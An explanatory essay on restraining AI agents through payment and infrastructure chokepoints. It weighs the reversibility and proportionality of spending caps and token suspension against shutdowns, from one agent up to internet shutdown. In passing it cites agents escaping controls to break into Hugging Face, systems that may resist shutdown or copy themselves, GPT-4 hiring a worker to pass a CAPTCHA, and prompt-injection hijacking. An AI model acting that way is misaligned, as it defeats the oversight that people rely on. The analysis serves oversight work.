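# Payment and Infrastructure Restrictions as a Way to Control AI Systems: Reversibility, Proportionality and Safeguards

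## What is an infrastructure chokepoint, and how could one restrain an AI system?

Payment and infrastructure restrictions are limits on the outside services an AI system can use, such as bank cards, rented computers, network connections and accounts on websites. Governments and firms have long applied such limits to people and companies through sanctions, frozen accounts and rules against money laundering. Since 2025, a few writers on AI have proposed applying them to AI systems. They hope to restrain a system that behaves dangerously without a hard shutdown, which means stopping the system itself or the machines and networks it runs on.

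The proposals concern AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying, sending or logging in, with little human approval of each step. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that a chatbot deals only with its user, whereas an agent deals directly with the world, for instance by using a flight booking website. Unlike ordinary software, an agent can also work from a loose instruction. According to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, Meta's Muse and other personal assistants had gained the ability to buy things for cardholders only in the preceding weeks, and such purchases were still few.

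A chokepoint is a service that many activities must pass through and few parties control, so those parties can watch or block the activities. For an AI agent that shops, a card network is the obvious candidate.

### Why networks concentrate

The theory comes from the study of economic sanctions. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) use the structure of networks to explain how the United States could penalise foreign firms with no presence on its soil. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman argue that most ties end up concentrated in a few hubs, whereas many scholars of globalisation expected them to spread into a web without a centre. Newcomers tend to link to nodes that already have many links, and a service that becomes more useful with each user attracts still more users. Central nodes also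 have more information about the network, so others connect to them to learn. Nobody plans these hubs, but they are hard to replace because a rival has to persuade a great many members to move at the same time.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s, competitors of First National City Bank of New York feared becoming dependent on a messaging system it was developing, so a group of European and American banks built a shared one. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year, which made it a larger chokepoint than the one the banks had set out to avoid.

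Whoever controls a hub can watch the traffic through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could see everybody. The controller can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state gains these powers only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to give its operator orders. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both, as long as they agreed with one another.

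The condition about institutions matters for AI agents because a payment network may be able to see and stop an agent's purchases even when no public body has the authority to make it do so. Farrell and Newman also wrote about states that coerce other states through private firms, but the firms that have stopped AI agents so far have mostly done so on their own initiative.

### One purchase, step by step

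Suppose a user who has already registered a card tells a shopping agent to reorder printer ink and spend no more than $40. Visa's developer tools let the agent's software record the instruction, confirm it with a passkey on the user's device, and later change or cancel it. Cancelling the instruction is the narrowest stop available, since it affects one agent and one person.

The agent provider is the company that runs the agent, as Meta runs Muse. It can refuse the task, remove the purchasing function or close the user's account. It also needs Visa's approval before it can use Visa's agent programme for real payments.

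The agent then needs a stored credential to pay with. Visa and Mastercard supply a token, which is a substitute number linked to the user's real card. PYMNTS's *Visa, Mastercard, PayPal Fuel Agentic AI Commerce Boom* compares the token to a credit card with parental controls, because it works only for that agent and the user decides what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. Mint reports that the token is sent with data about the user's request, the spending limit and whether the agent is trusted. Cancelling the token cuts off the agent but leaves the user's card working. However, a user can also type the ordinary card number into the agent, in which case the payment includes none of this data.

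Merchants can block AI agents at checkout. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse from making purchases, and in November United Airlines said it would keep personal AI assistants out of its booking systems. Walmart chose to allow agents and distinguish their purchases from those that customers start themselves.

If the merchant accepts the order, its bank, called the acquiring bank, sends a payment request into the card network. An acquiring bank can act against a fake shop by refusing to serve it, but it knows much less about who or what is buying than about the merchant.

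The card network carries the request to the user's bank and writes the rules that both banks follow. It can suspend a single token, or it can expel an agent provider from its programme, which would affect every bank and shop on the network at once. It can also monitor agents' transactions. Mastercard's Agent Pay scheme ties each transaction to a specific authorised interaction, so that the user can see which agent acted. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that both networks have released products for managing the risks of agents. They are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, a counterpart to the identity checks banks run on their customers.

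The bank that issued the user's card makes the final decision to approve or decline a payment. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents whose users gave them a card number, while cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup work when the customer allows it. Executives at other large banks told the Journal that detecting and blocking agents ranges from difficult to impossible. The payments company Stripe already offers a way around the issuing bank. It can give the agent a one-time virtual card for the exact amount, then charge the user's real card, even if Chase issued it.

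So private firms can stop an agent at almost every point in the chain, and several have done so for commercial reasons. Banks worry about fraud, returned goods and legal liability, and merchants worry about knowing less about their customers. Accounts differ on how clear liability is. Munday (2026) says in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* that whoever deploys an agent stays legally responsible for what it does. But six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, complained in September 2026 of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" when purchases go wrong, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). A firm with these concerns has reason to block agents that are merely inconvenient, and it may be unable to tell which ones are dangerous.

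### The other layers

Payment is one of several possible chokepoints. An agent runs on chips, usually in a cloud provider's data centre, and the provider can close the account that rents them. It also needs a network connection, and Farrell and Newman note that 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents travels through only roughly 300 cables. The platforms where it acts, which include shops, marketplaces and social networks, can each suspend an account.

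These layers depend on one another. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) follows an imaginary entrepreneur who wants to sell a small piece of software online. He needs an account, a credit card and a code sent to his phone to register a web address, then business details and a card again to rent servers from a cloud company. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who work for a payments start-up, see these requirements as obstacles that keep AI agents out of markets. Anyone who wants to restrain an agent could use the same requirements, many of which depend on a card.

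### Denton's proposal

In September 2025, Peter Denton's post *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* made the case for using the payment layer. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, but the post appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views, and does not state the Bank's position.

Denton notes that an AI agent may run across several cloud services and countries, so there is often no single physical off-switch, and that some agents may resist a shutdown. Most proposals for controlling AI target the computing power that developers need to train a model. Denton also wants controls on what a model can do once it is in use. He uses the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's term "unhobbling" for making an already trained model much more capable without much extra computing power, for example through better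 prompts or access to tools such as a web browser.

Denton describes money as one of these tools, and perhaps a crucial one. Financial access, the ability to hold, receive or spend money through an account, card or wallet, would let an agent hire people for tasks it cannot do itself. Denton's example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that in 2023 hired a worker on Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. An agent with money could also rent computers to copy itself onto, or buy advertising to change what people think of AI. Without financial access, Denton writes, AI systems "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. The only errant purchase the post describes is much smaller in scale. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without first asking the journalist it was working for.

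Denton then argues that finance is a good place to exert control because it is quantifiable, concentrated, detectable and excludable. The list comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who apply it to computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They note that training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Computing power is also easy to measure, a seller can withhold chips from a buyer, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can copy and share them.

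Some items on the list apply to money better than others. Payments are already expressed as numbers, so a spending cap needs no new way to measure them. Concentration is also easy to show, at least for UK card payments. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025), people used cards for 61 per cent of all UK payments in 2023. Travel Weekly quotes the same regulator's finding that Mastercard and Visa account for 95 per cent of transactions on UK-issued cards.

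Exclusion also has a solid basis in regulated finance. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that a software agent cannot be a party to a transaction there until somebody opens an account and passes identity and money-laundering checks. Cryptocurrency wallets need no such account, but Denton replies that most of what an agent would want to buy still requires ordinary money at some point. Withholding a chip works whoever the buyer is, while a ban on payments by agents works only if the bank can tell that an agent is paying, which makes detection the weakest of the four. Banks see every payment, but their own executives doubt they can tell which ones come from agents. Tokens identify agents whose users enrol them, but a user with something to hide has little reason to enrol.

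Denton draws on Chan and colleagues for the design of the controls. They propose "agent infrastructure", shared systems outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which improve road safety by changing the road instead of training the driver. One example is the agent channel, a separate entrance through which agents reach a service. If a malicious text began to spread between agents and hijack them, the service could close this entrance and keep the human one open. Another is the oversight layer, which detects when an agent's action needs attention and lets a person or a trusted program reject it.

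Denton suggests five possible regulations. Each has a fairly close relative in the earlier paper.

| Denton's measure | What it could mean in practice | Nearest idea in Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory registration of wallets that agents control | An authority can find out which agent uses a wallet and who answers for it | Identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person, and agent IDs |
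| Tighter management of APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service | Agents reach the payment service on separate terms | Agent channels |
| Limits on the purpose, volume or value of payments | An agent may buy groceries up to a set sum, but no computing power | Special rules inside an agent channel |
| Flagging and escalation of unusual activity | A strange payment goes to somebody for review | Oversight layers |
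| Powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations | Payment firms refuse agents' payments at once | Closing the agent channel |

Together these measures would produce a two-tier financial system, in which people keep the freedom they now have over their own money and agents pay under separate, tighter rules. But a shopping agent pays with a person's money, so restrictions on agents also affect the person who relies on one. Denton concedes that the boundary between human and agent activity will blur. In early 2025, Chan and colleagues warned of a related problem. Agents might soon use ordinary websites well enough to need no separate interface, which made it urgent to build one that agents would prefer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on their work and still rates the infrastructure for detecting and remedying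 harmful behaviour as less mature.

Denton calls the whole strategy "reversible unhobbling", which means giving AI systems access to tools in a form that somebody can control and revoke. In the post, "reversible" means both that an authority can withdraw an agent's access to money and that lawmakers can relax the rules later if fears about agents prove overstated. Both meanings concern reversibility of access, or whether a restriction can be lifted and the service restored. Neither meaning covers reversibility of effects, or whether people's losses during the restriction can be made good. For example, if a small business's purchasing agent loses its card for a week, the business may not win back the customers who went elsewhere, even after the card is restored.

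The post also leaves open who would hold these powers. Denton suggests that a central bank might control the emergency measures where financial stability is at stake, consumer regulators might run the register of wallets, and industry might set the API standards. A new authority could also do all of this. Denton's colleague Munday followed up the post in May 2026 and found that the groundwork was still missing, since some standards for identifying agents worked only with particular card networks. A register that relied on one of these standards would miss agents that pay in other ways.

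Official bodies have since begun to act, though their focus is the safety of banks and payments. In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England Deputy Governor Breeden (2026) treated payments by agents as a question of financial stability and said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, interpreted the speech as a sign of bespoke rules to come. Mint reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework in November 2026 that puts autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier.

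Denton's case depends on three claims, which he asserts more than he argues for. The first is that limits on an agent's financial access can be reversed. The second is that they can be adjusted to fit the danger, from a cap on one agent's spending to a refusal of all payments by agents. The third is that they would work, meaning that an agent without money would lose most of its power to do harm.

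## Why are payment restrictions thought easier to undo than a shutdown?

When a card network suspends an agent's token, it changes an entry in a database. It can change the entry back the next day, and the agent can then make purchases as before, because the suspension has not destroyed or dismantled anything. Denton is therefore right that access is reversible. He describes the withdrawal of payment services as a de facto "kill switch", although the services can be restored.

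How reversible the effects are depends on what happened, while the service was off, to the people who relied on it. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". On this account, the degree of reversibility depends on how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke the decision and how far something else can replace what people lost.

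If a small business's AI purchasing agent loses its payment card for a week, the disruption depends largely on whether the owner can place the orders by hand. That is hard if the agent was dealing with hundreds of suppliers, even though restoring the card is as easy as it would be with only a few.

Economists use the word hysteresis for an effect that persists after its cause has gone. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of foreign firms' sales in the United States, which outlasted the rise in the dollar that caused them. Customers lost during a payment restriction can likewise stay away after it is lifted. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests asking both how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could reverse it if they tried. A backlog of orders clears once the card works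 again, but customers who have found another supplier return only if the business wins them back, which costs money.

Payments are often harder to undo than restrictions on them. A bank can restore an agent's payment access within minutes but may be unable to retrieve money the agent has already spent. Cardholders can dispute a purchase and sometimes get a refund, but recovering a completed bank transfer or cryptocurrency payment usually requires the recipient's cooperation. Even a refund does not undo what the money bought. If an agent hires somebody or buys advertising, the worker may have done the job and the public may have seen the advertisements before anybody notices.

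A bank has reason to stop a suspicious payment first and investigate afterwards, because it can release a delayed payment but may not be able to recall a completed one. This argument works well for holding one payment for an hour, but it weakens as the hold gets longer and covers more payments, because late wages and missed rent also cause harm that the eventual payment does not repair.

### From stopping one agent to shutting down the internet

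Hard shutdowns differ from one another at least as much as they differ from payment restrictions. The smallest affect a single agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials that the agent needs, so using it is closer to suspending a payment token than to switching off a machine.

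OpenAI overhauled its procedure after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Axios, an AI monitor will read the agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible when staff can restart the agent and few outsiders depend on it.

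The next step up is to stop a whole model. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require companies that build the most advanced models to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those models when a catastrophe threatens.

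None of those three measures requires destroying the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company stores as files. If the company takes the model out of service, it still has the files and can load them again later, so stopping one model is technically reversible, just as suspending a card is. The effects on users are similar too, since a firm that has built its product on the model loses it until the company brings it back. Only deleting every copy of the weights would be permanent.

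At this level, restoring access is about as easy after a shutdown as after a payment restriction. Payment restrictions are less disruptive, though, because an agent without money can still draft letters and write code, while a shutdown makes the model unavailable to all its users.

Closing a data centre affects many more people, because customers with no connection to the dangerous system may have their own programs running there. The machines can be restarted, but those customers will have lost the time in between. Closing one building may also fail to stop a system that runs across several.

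The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should work only with a valid licence. The issuer could stop the chips by withdrawing the licence and restart them by renewing it. If engineers could make such chips secure, a shutdown of computing power might be about as easy to lift as a payment ban. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

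The most drastic options are shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer (2025) examined both for the research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that a rogue AI threatened a catastrophe and had spread, or was about to spread, around the world. He considered only measures the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

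Vermeer looked at three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Stopping the routing of traffic between networks.** The government would need simultaneous control of nearly all the large companies that form the internet's backbone, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- **Shutting down the domain name system.** This is the directory that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run the servers at its root, and nine have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical route. But many other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.
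- **Physically disconnecting cables and exchanges.** There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and, by one count, over 1,500 exchanges where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through.

Any of these would do great harm if it worked. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, public safety, traffic control and finance among the things that depend on the internet, so a successful internet shutdown would also restrict payments for nearly everybody. It would only contain the rogue system, and people would have to organise the system's removal without the internet.

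Detonating nuclear warheads at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* warns that the pulse could shut down power plants, mobile phone towers and electronic devices. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. The effect on computers would be uncertain because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field to a tenth of its strength. The pulse might also cripple the electricity grid that people would need in order to respond, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

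Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He therefore recommends planning and international coordination before a crisis, and most emphasises preventing one. He suggests authorities might instead cut power to a cluster of data centres or to a region where they can identify specific targets.

Payment restrictions look easiest to undo when compared with these extreme measures. A bank can reissue a payment token, but a warhead's detonation is irreversible and a burnt-out transformer must be physically repaired or replaced. However, authorities are unlikely ever to face that choice, because they would not expect cancelling a card to stop a system dangerous enough to justify an electromagnetic pulse. They are more likely to choose between suspending an agent's payments, pausing the model and closing a data centre. These options differ less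 in reversibility, and the differences depend mainly on how many other people use the same service.

### What a pause is worth

A more general argument for reversible measures comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop or preserve a piece of land when development is permanent and the value of preserving it is uncertain. Preserving the land for now keeps both choices open until more information arrives. Economists call the value of that flexibility quasi-option value, or simply option value.

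Pindyck illustrates the same idea with a factory. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building the factory now is worth $300 on average. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price goes up, the opportunity is worth $386. The option to wait is worth the $86 difference because a firm that builds now cannot get its $800 back if the price falls.

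In the general formula, A and B are the payoffs of two choices, both of which depend on something still unknown, and E is an average weighted by probability.

Option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is the expected payoff from learning the truth and then choosing the better option, and the second is the expected payoff from having to choose now, using averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made without the information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this formula covers both his work with Arrow and the theory of business investment that Dixit and Pindyck published in 1994. OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites later work by Traeger that treats the two concepts as distinct but related.

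Suppose an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. It will do 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous and provide 100 units of benefit if it is harmless. An authority can leave it alone, remove it permanently, or pause it and investigate.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% × 1,000 | 50 |
| Remove the system permanently | 95% × 100 | 95 |
| Pause it at a cost of 3, then investigate perfectly | 3 | 3 |
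| Pause it, but the investigation misses a fifth of dangerous systems | 3 + (5% × 1/5 × 1,000) | 13 |
| The same, and the pause destroys 40% of a harmless system's value | 13 + (95% × 40) | 51 |

If the authority had to make a final decision at once, it should leave the system alone, because the expected loss would be 50, compared with 95 for removing it. If it could first learn without any loss whether the system was dangerous, it would remove only a dangerous system, and the expected loss would be zero. The option value is therefore 50, which is the most the authority should accept losing to find out. A pause that causes a loss of 3 is well worth it, even if the investigation misses one dangerous system in five.

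The last row of the table illustrates the two senses of reversibility. The authority restores full access to every harmless system, but it would have done slightly better to do nothing, because the pause did lasting damage. With this investigation, pausing is worthwhile only if it destroys less than about 39 per cent of a harmless system's value.

The best choice also depends on how likely the system is to be dangerous. With the imperfect investigation and no lasting damage from the pause, pausing has the smallest expected loss when that probability is between about 0.4 and 32 per cent. Below that range, the authority should leave the system alone, and above it, permanent removal is better because the authority would release too many dangerous systems after investigating them. If the pause destroys 40 per cent of a harmless system's value, the range shrinks to between about 5 and 22 per cent.

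A measure that can be lifted is therefore not always the best one. Similarly, the firm in Pindyck's factory example should build at once if the factory cost less than $642, because it would lose more revenue by waiting than the flexibility is worth.

The example leaves out a second kind of mistake, removing a harmless system. If the imperfect investigation also led the authority to remove one in ten harmless systems, the expected loss would rise from 13 to 22.5, not counting any lasting damage from the pause.

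Fisher points out that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. In Arrow and Fisher's model, information about the future arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning".

AI systems may not fit that assumption. A suspended agent cannot make the purchases that might have shown whether it was dangerous, so investigators have to rely on old records and tests. They might learn more from a low spending cap than from a complete ban, since the agent would go on acting where they could watch it. For the same reason, a payment restriction may produce more evidence than a hard shutdown. But if the system is dangerous, it stays active while they gather that evidence.

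The example also assumes that a dangerous system does no harm during the pause. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy. Postponing action avoids spending that can't be recovered, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of that damage may also be irreversible. Delay can therefore remove some options while preserving others.

The case for restricting an AI system's payments depends on how much the system can do without money, as well as on how easily a bank can restore its card. Pausing the whole model is the alternative, and either measure allows time for an investigation. Suppose that suspending payments causes a loss of 3, while pausing the model causes a loss of 10 because it interrupts everything the model does. Suppose also that the paused model can do no harm, and that a perfect investigation follows in either case. Suspending payments is then the better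 choice only if a dangerous system without money would do less than 14 per cent of its full harm before the investigation ended. Above that level, the harm would outweigh the 7 saved by not pausing the model.

### When it is safe to lift a restriction

Even if a restriction can be lifted, people must still decide when to lift it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) discusses this decision for catastrophic incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The paper distinguishes accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against human control.

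For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, set up in advance like the trading halts on stock exchanges. He expects an accident to end once the breaker disconnects the systems that keep triggering one another. Operators can then investigate and reconnect them, so he wants the breaker to reset quickly.

For deliberate resistance, he recommends escalating measures. Officials authorise each one, with more senior approval for more severe steps, and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. A quick reset would be a weakness here because the system would still be trying to cause the danger.

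Gruetzemacher sorts both kinds of response into three classes by severity. Class 0 covers local measures, up to the disruption of a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres, disrupting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 is a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could affect medical care, food and water for billions of people. As a rule of thumb, he proposes using a class of measures only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measures would. He generally rules out automatic circuit breakers for Class 2 because a false positive would be disastrous.

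Gruetzemacher wants responders to target five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system needs to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Payment systems are not among them. An AI system can still run without money, although it may achieve less, so his framework offers little support for payment restrictions as a way to contain a hostile system.

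Gruetzemacher offers more support for using payment restrictions in accidents. In one of his examples, AI systems compete for resources so quickly that they drain energy supplies or the ready money that markets need to function. Automatically pausing their payments would interrupt that competition directly, and banks could lift the pause once they had found the cause. He also thinks that people could build circuit breakers now without much political difficulty, whereas escalating measures need the kind of authorisation that governments reserve for national security.

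The main objection to relying on reversibility applies to both payment restrictions and shutdowns. If responders lift containment before they have removed the threat, Gruetzemacher writes, they in effect reset "the clock to the pre-containment conditions". Likewise, if nobody has corrected the agent, changed its instructions or dealt with the person directing it, the danger returns when a payment ban is lifted. In the invented example, premature release accounts for 10 of the 13 units of expected cost when the investigation misses a fifth of dangerous systems. A restriction that is easy to lift may even make premature release more likely, because the people losing money have an obvious remedy to demand.

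Gruetzemacher notes that containment does more damage the longer it takes to remove the threat. An authority that waits for proof of safety may wait a very long time, especially since proving that a system is harmless can be harder than finding evidence that it is dangerous. For the owner of a harmless agent, a suspension that is never lifted is the same as a permanent ban. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover how to detect and verify a threat. He also does not explain how responders would tell an accident from deliberate resistance during an incident, although the choice between a quick reset and a long hold depends on that distinction.

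A partial solution is to restore access in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests that after a circuit breaker trips, systems should restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay in it until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. Payments suit this approach because a bank could first let the agent spend small sums, with its user approving each purchase, and then raise the limit. That would reduce the harm from releasing a dangerous agent too early and the losses from holding a harmless one too long. It would work less well for a business whose agent makes only large purchases.

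Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that systems stay disconnected if the mechanism itself is compromised. For payments, a fault in the monitoring software could then stop purchases by every agent it covered, including the harmless ones. A card network would have to weigh that disruption against the danger of letting unmonitored payments through.

The best argument for restrictions that are easy to lift may be that authorities can use them early. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anybody detects the risk. It recommends rapid, flexible measures but finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, officials may hesitate to close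 a data centre on weak evidence, since a mistaken closure would be expensive. Gruetzemacher expects them to act more readily when they know their measures will do only manageable harm. In the invented example, permanent removal is better than doing nothing only if the chance of danger is above about 9 per cent, while the threshold for a pause that does no lasting damage is less than half of 1 per cent.

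Acting on such weak evidence means restricting many harmless systems. If an authority suspended every agent with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 99 of every 100 suspended agents would be harmless. Each suspension might be brief and do little harm, but the harm to the agents' owners would add up, and the authority might never learn the total.

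## How can a restriction be matched to the size of the danger?

The damage a restriction does to harmless agents and their owners depends on how severe it is and how many agents it covers. Denton claims that authorities can adjust both when they restrict payments. Courts already have a test for whether a government's restriction on a person or company is proportionate, and it can help authorities choose the adjustment that fits the danger.

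### The courts' four questions

British judges usually put the test as four questions, following the Supreme Court's 2013 judgment in *Bank Mellat*, a case about financial restrictions on an Iranian bank:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting somebody's rights?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could the authority use a less intrusive measure without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness?
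4. Does the measure's contribution to the aim outweigh the harm to the people it restricts?

When an AI agent uses an account, the rights at stake belong to the person or firm that owns the money. The proportionality test binds public authorities, so a card network acting on its own initiative would not normally have to meet it, though it could choose to ask the same questions.

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent usually spends about £400 a week on stock. One night it spends £3,000 renting computers from a company the shop has never used. Somebody may have hijacked the agent, or the owner may have started a new project without telling the bank.

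An authority that wants to restrict the account must first say what danger it aims to prevent. Preventing fraud is clearly an important enough aim, and so is preventing an AI system from renting computers to copy itself onto. Odd behavior by the agent is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't by itself give the authority a specific danger to prevent.

The authority must then explain how blocking payments would reduce the danger. The connection is clear in this case, because the agent has to pay for the computers. If the agent were instead sending threatening emails from a server its owner had already paid for, suspending its card would not stop the emails, so the restriction would fail the test even if it did little harm.

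The authority should next consider milder measures. The bank could refuse payments to computing companies, or hold any payment above £100 until the owner approves it. If either would work about as well, the authority should not suspend the whole account, because the shop still needs to buy stock. Courts generally allow some leeway here, since someone can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure afterwards.

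Weighing the benefit against the harm is the hardest part. A rough version of the calculation is:

Expected benefit = chance that the agent is dangerous × harm it would do × share of that harm the measure prevents

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that an agent is dangerous. A spending cap costs the owner £5 and prevents 60 per cent of the harm, while a suspension costs £200 and prevents 90 per cent. If a dangerous agent would do £20,000 of harm, the cap has an expected net benefit of £235 and the suspension £160, so the cap is better. If it would do £50,000 of harm, the figures are £595 and £700, so suspension is better. Suspension becomes the better choice once the possible harm exceeds £32,500. A larger possible harm can therefore justify a harsher measure even when the evidence against the agent is equally weak.

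Courts do not make calculations like this, and in practice most of the inputs would be guesses. Judges also have months to consider a case, while a bank has seconds to approve a payment, so an authority has to prepare its milder measures in advance. Otherwise, suspension may be the only measure available when it needs to act.

### A ladder of measures

The measures below run roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

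| Measure | What it does to the agent | A case it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Nothing, but investigators can later reconstruct what it bought | No sign of danger |
| Flagging | Its payment goes through and somebody reviews it | A first purchase from an unfamiliar seller |
| Spending cap | It can pay only up to a set amount | A fault that makes it repeat orders |
| Limit on purpose | It can buy only certain goods or pay only certain sellers | A grocery agent that starts renting computers |
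| Delay | Its payments wait, and the owner or bank can cancel them | A possible hijacking |
| Read-only access | It can see the account but cannot pay, a line some banks drew in 2026 | An agent whose judgement the bank doesn't trust |
| Suspension | It cannot use the account until somebody restores it | Strong evidence of danger, with an investigation under way |
| Revocation | It loses its authority for good and would need a new grant | Confirmed misuse |
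| Denial to a class | No agent of a given kind can pay | A dangerous flaw that many agents share |

The order is only approximate. A one-hour delay makes no difference when an agent is buying printer ink, but it makes the agent useless for buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. A spending cap of £1 is close to a suspension. To choose the least intrusive measure, an authority has to know something about what the agent does for its owner.

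Unlike the other rows, the last row concerns how many agents a restriction covers. This breadth is a separate scale, which runs from one payment to one agent, all of one user's agents, all agents that run on one model, and finally all agents. Any measure in the table can apply at any breadth. A mild cap on every agent in the country might do more total damage than the suspension of a single agent.

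How broad a restriction should be depends on the cause of the danger. If a malicious web page has hijacked one agent, suspending that agent is enough, and the owner's other agents can keep running. If the user is directing the agent to commit fraud, the restriction has to cover the user, who could otherwise start another agent. A faulty update to a model could affect every agent that runs on it, whoever owns them. To restrict only those agents, payment firms would need payment records that identify the model. If the records identified only the agent's provider, the firms would have to restrict the provider's unaffected agents too.

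### What agent payment systems can already do

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, has the most detailed public rules for limiting what an agent spends. Google created it as an open standard, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, now develops it. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user authorises an agent by signing a mandate, a digital record that nobody can alter without detection. A user who is present signs a closed mandate for one specific purchase. To let the agent buy something later without supervision, the user signs an open mandate containing limits. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate, which the merchant and payment firms check against those limits.

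The limits cover several of the measures in the table:

- the largest amount for one payment
- a total budget for repeated payments
- how often the agent may pay, and how many times
- which sellers it may pay, and from which card or account
- which goods it may buy, and how many
- the dates between which a payment may take place

For example, a café owner could let an agent buy coffee beans from two suppliers, once a week, for up to £80 at a time and £300 in total. After three £80 purchases, the payment firms must refuse a fourth at the same price, because it would bring the total to £320.

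Ordinary software has to make these checks, even if a firm uses an AI system for other parts of the sale. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an outsider's text tricks an AI system into following the instructions it contains. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker. Somebody who hijacks the café's agent might make it buy stale beans, but the café can lose no more than £300. Gong calls this general approach "bounded autonomy" and argues that its purpose is to widen the range of actions people can safely delegate. On this view, owners can give an agent money only because they can cap its spending in advance, so the cap restricts a harmless agent very little.

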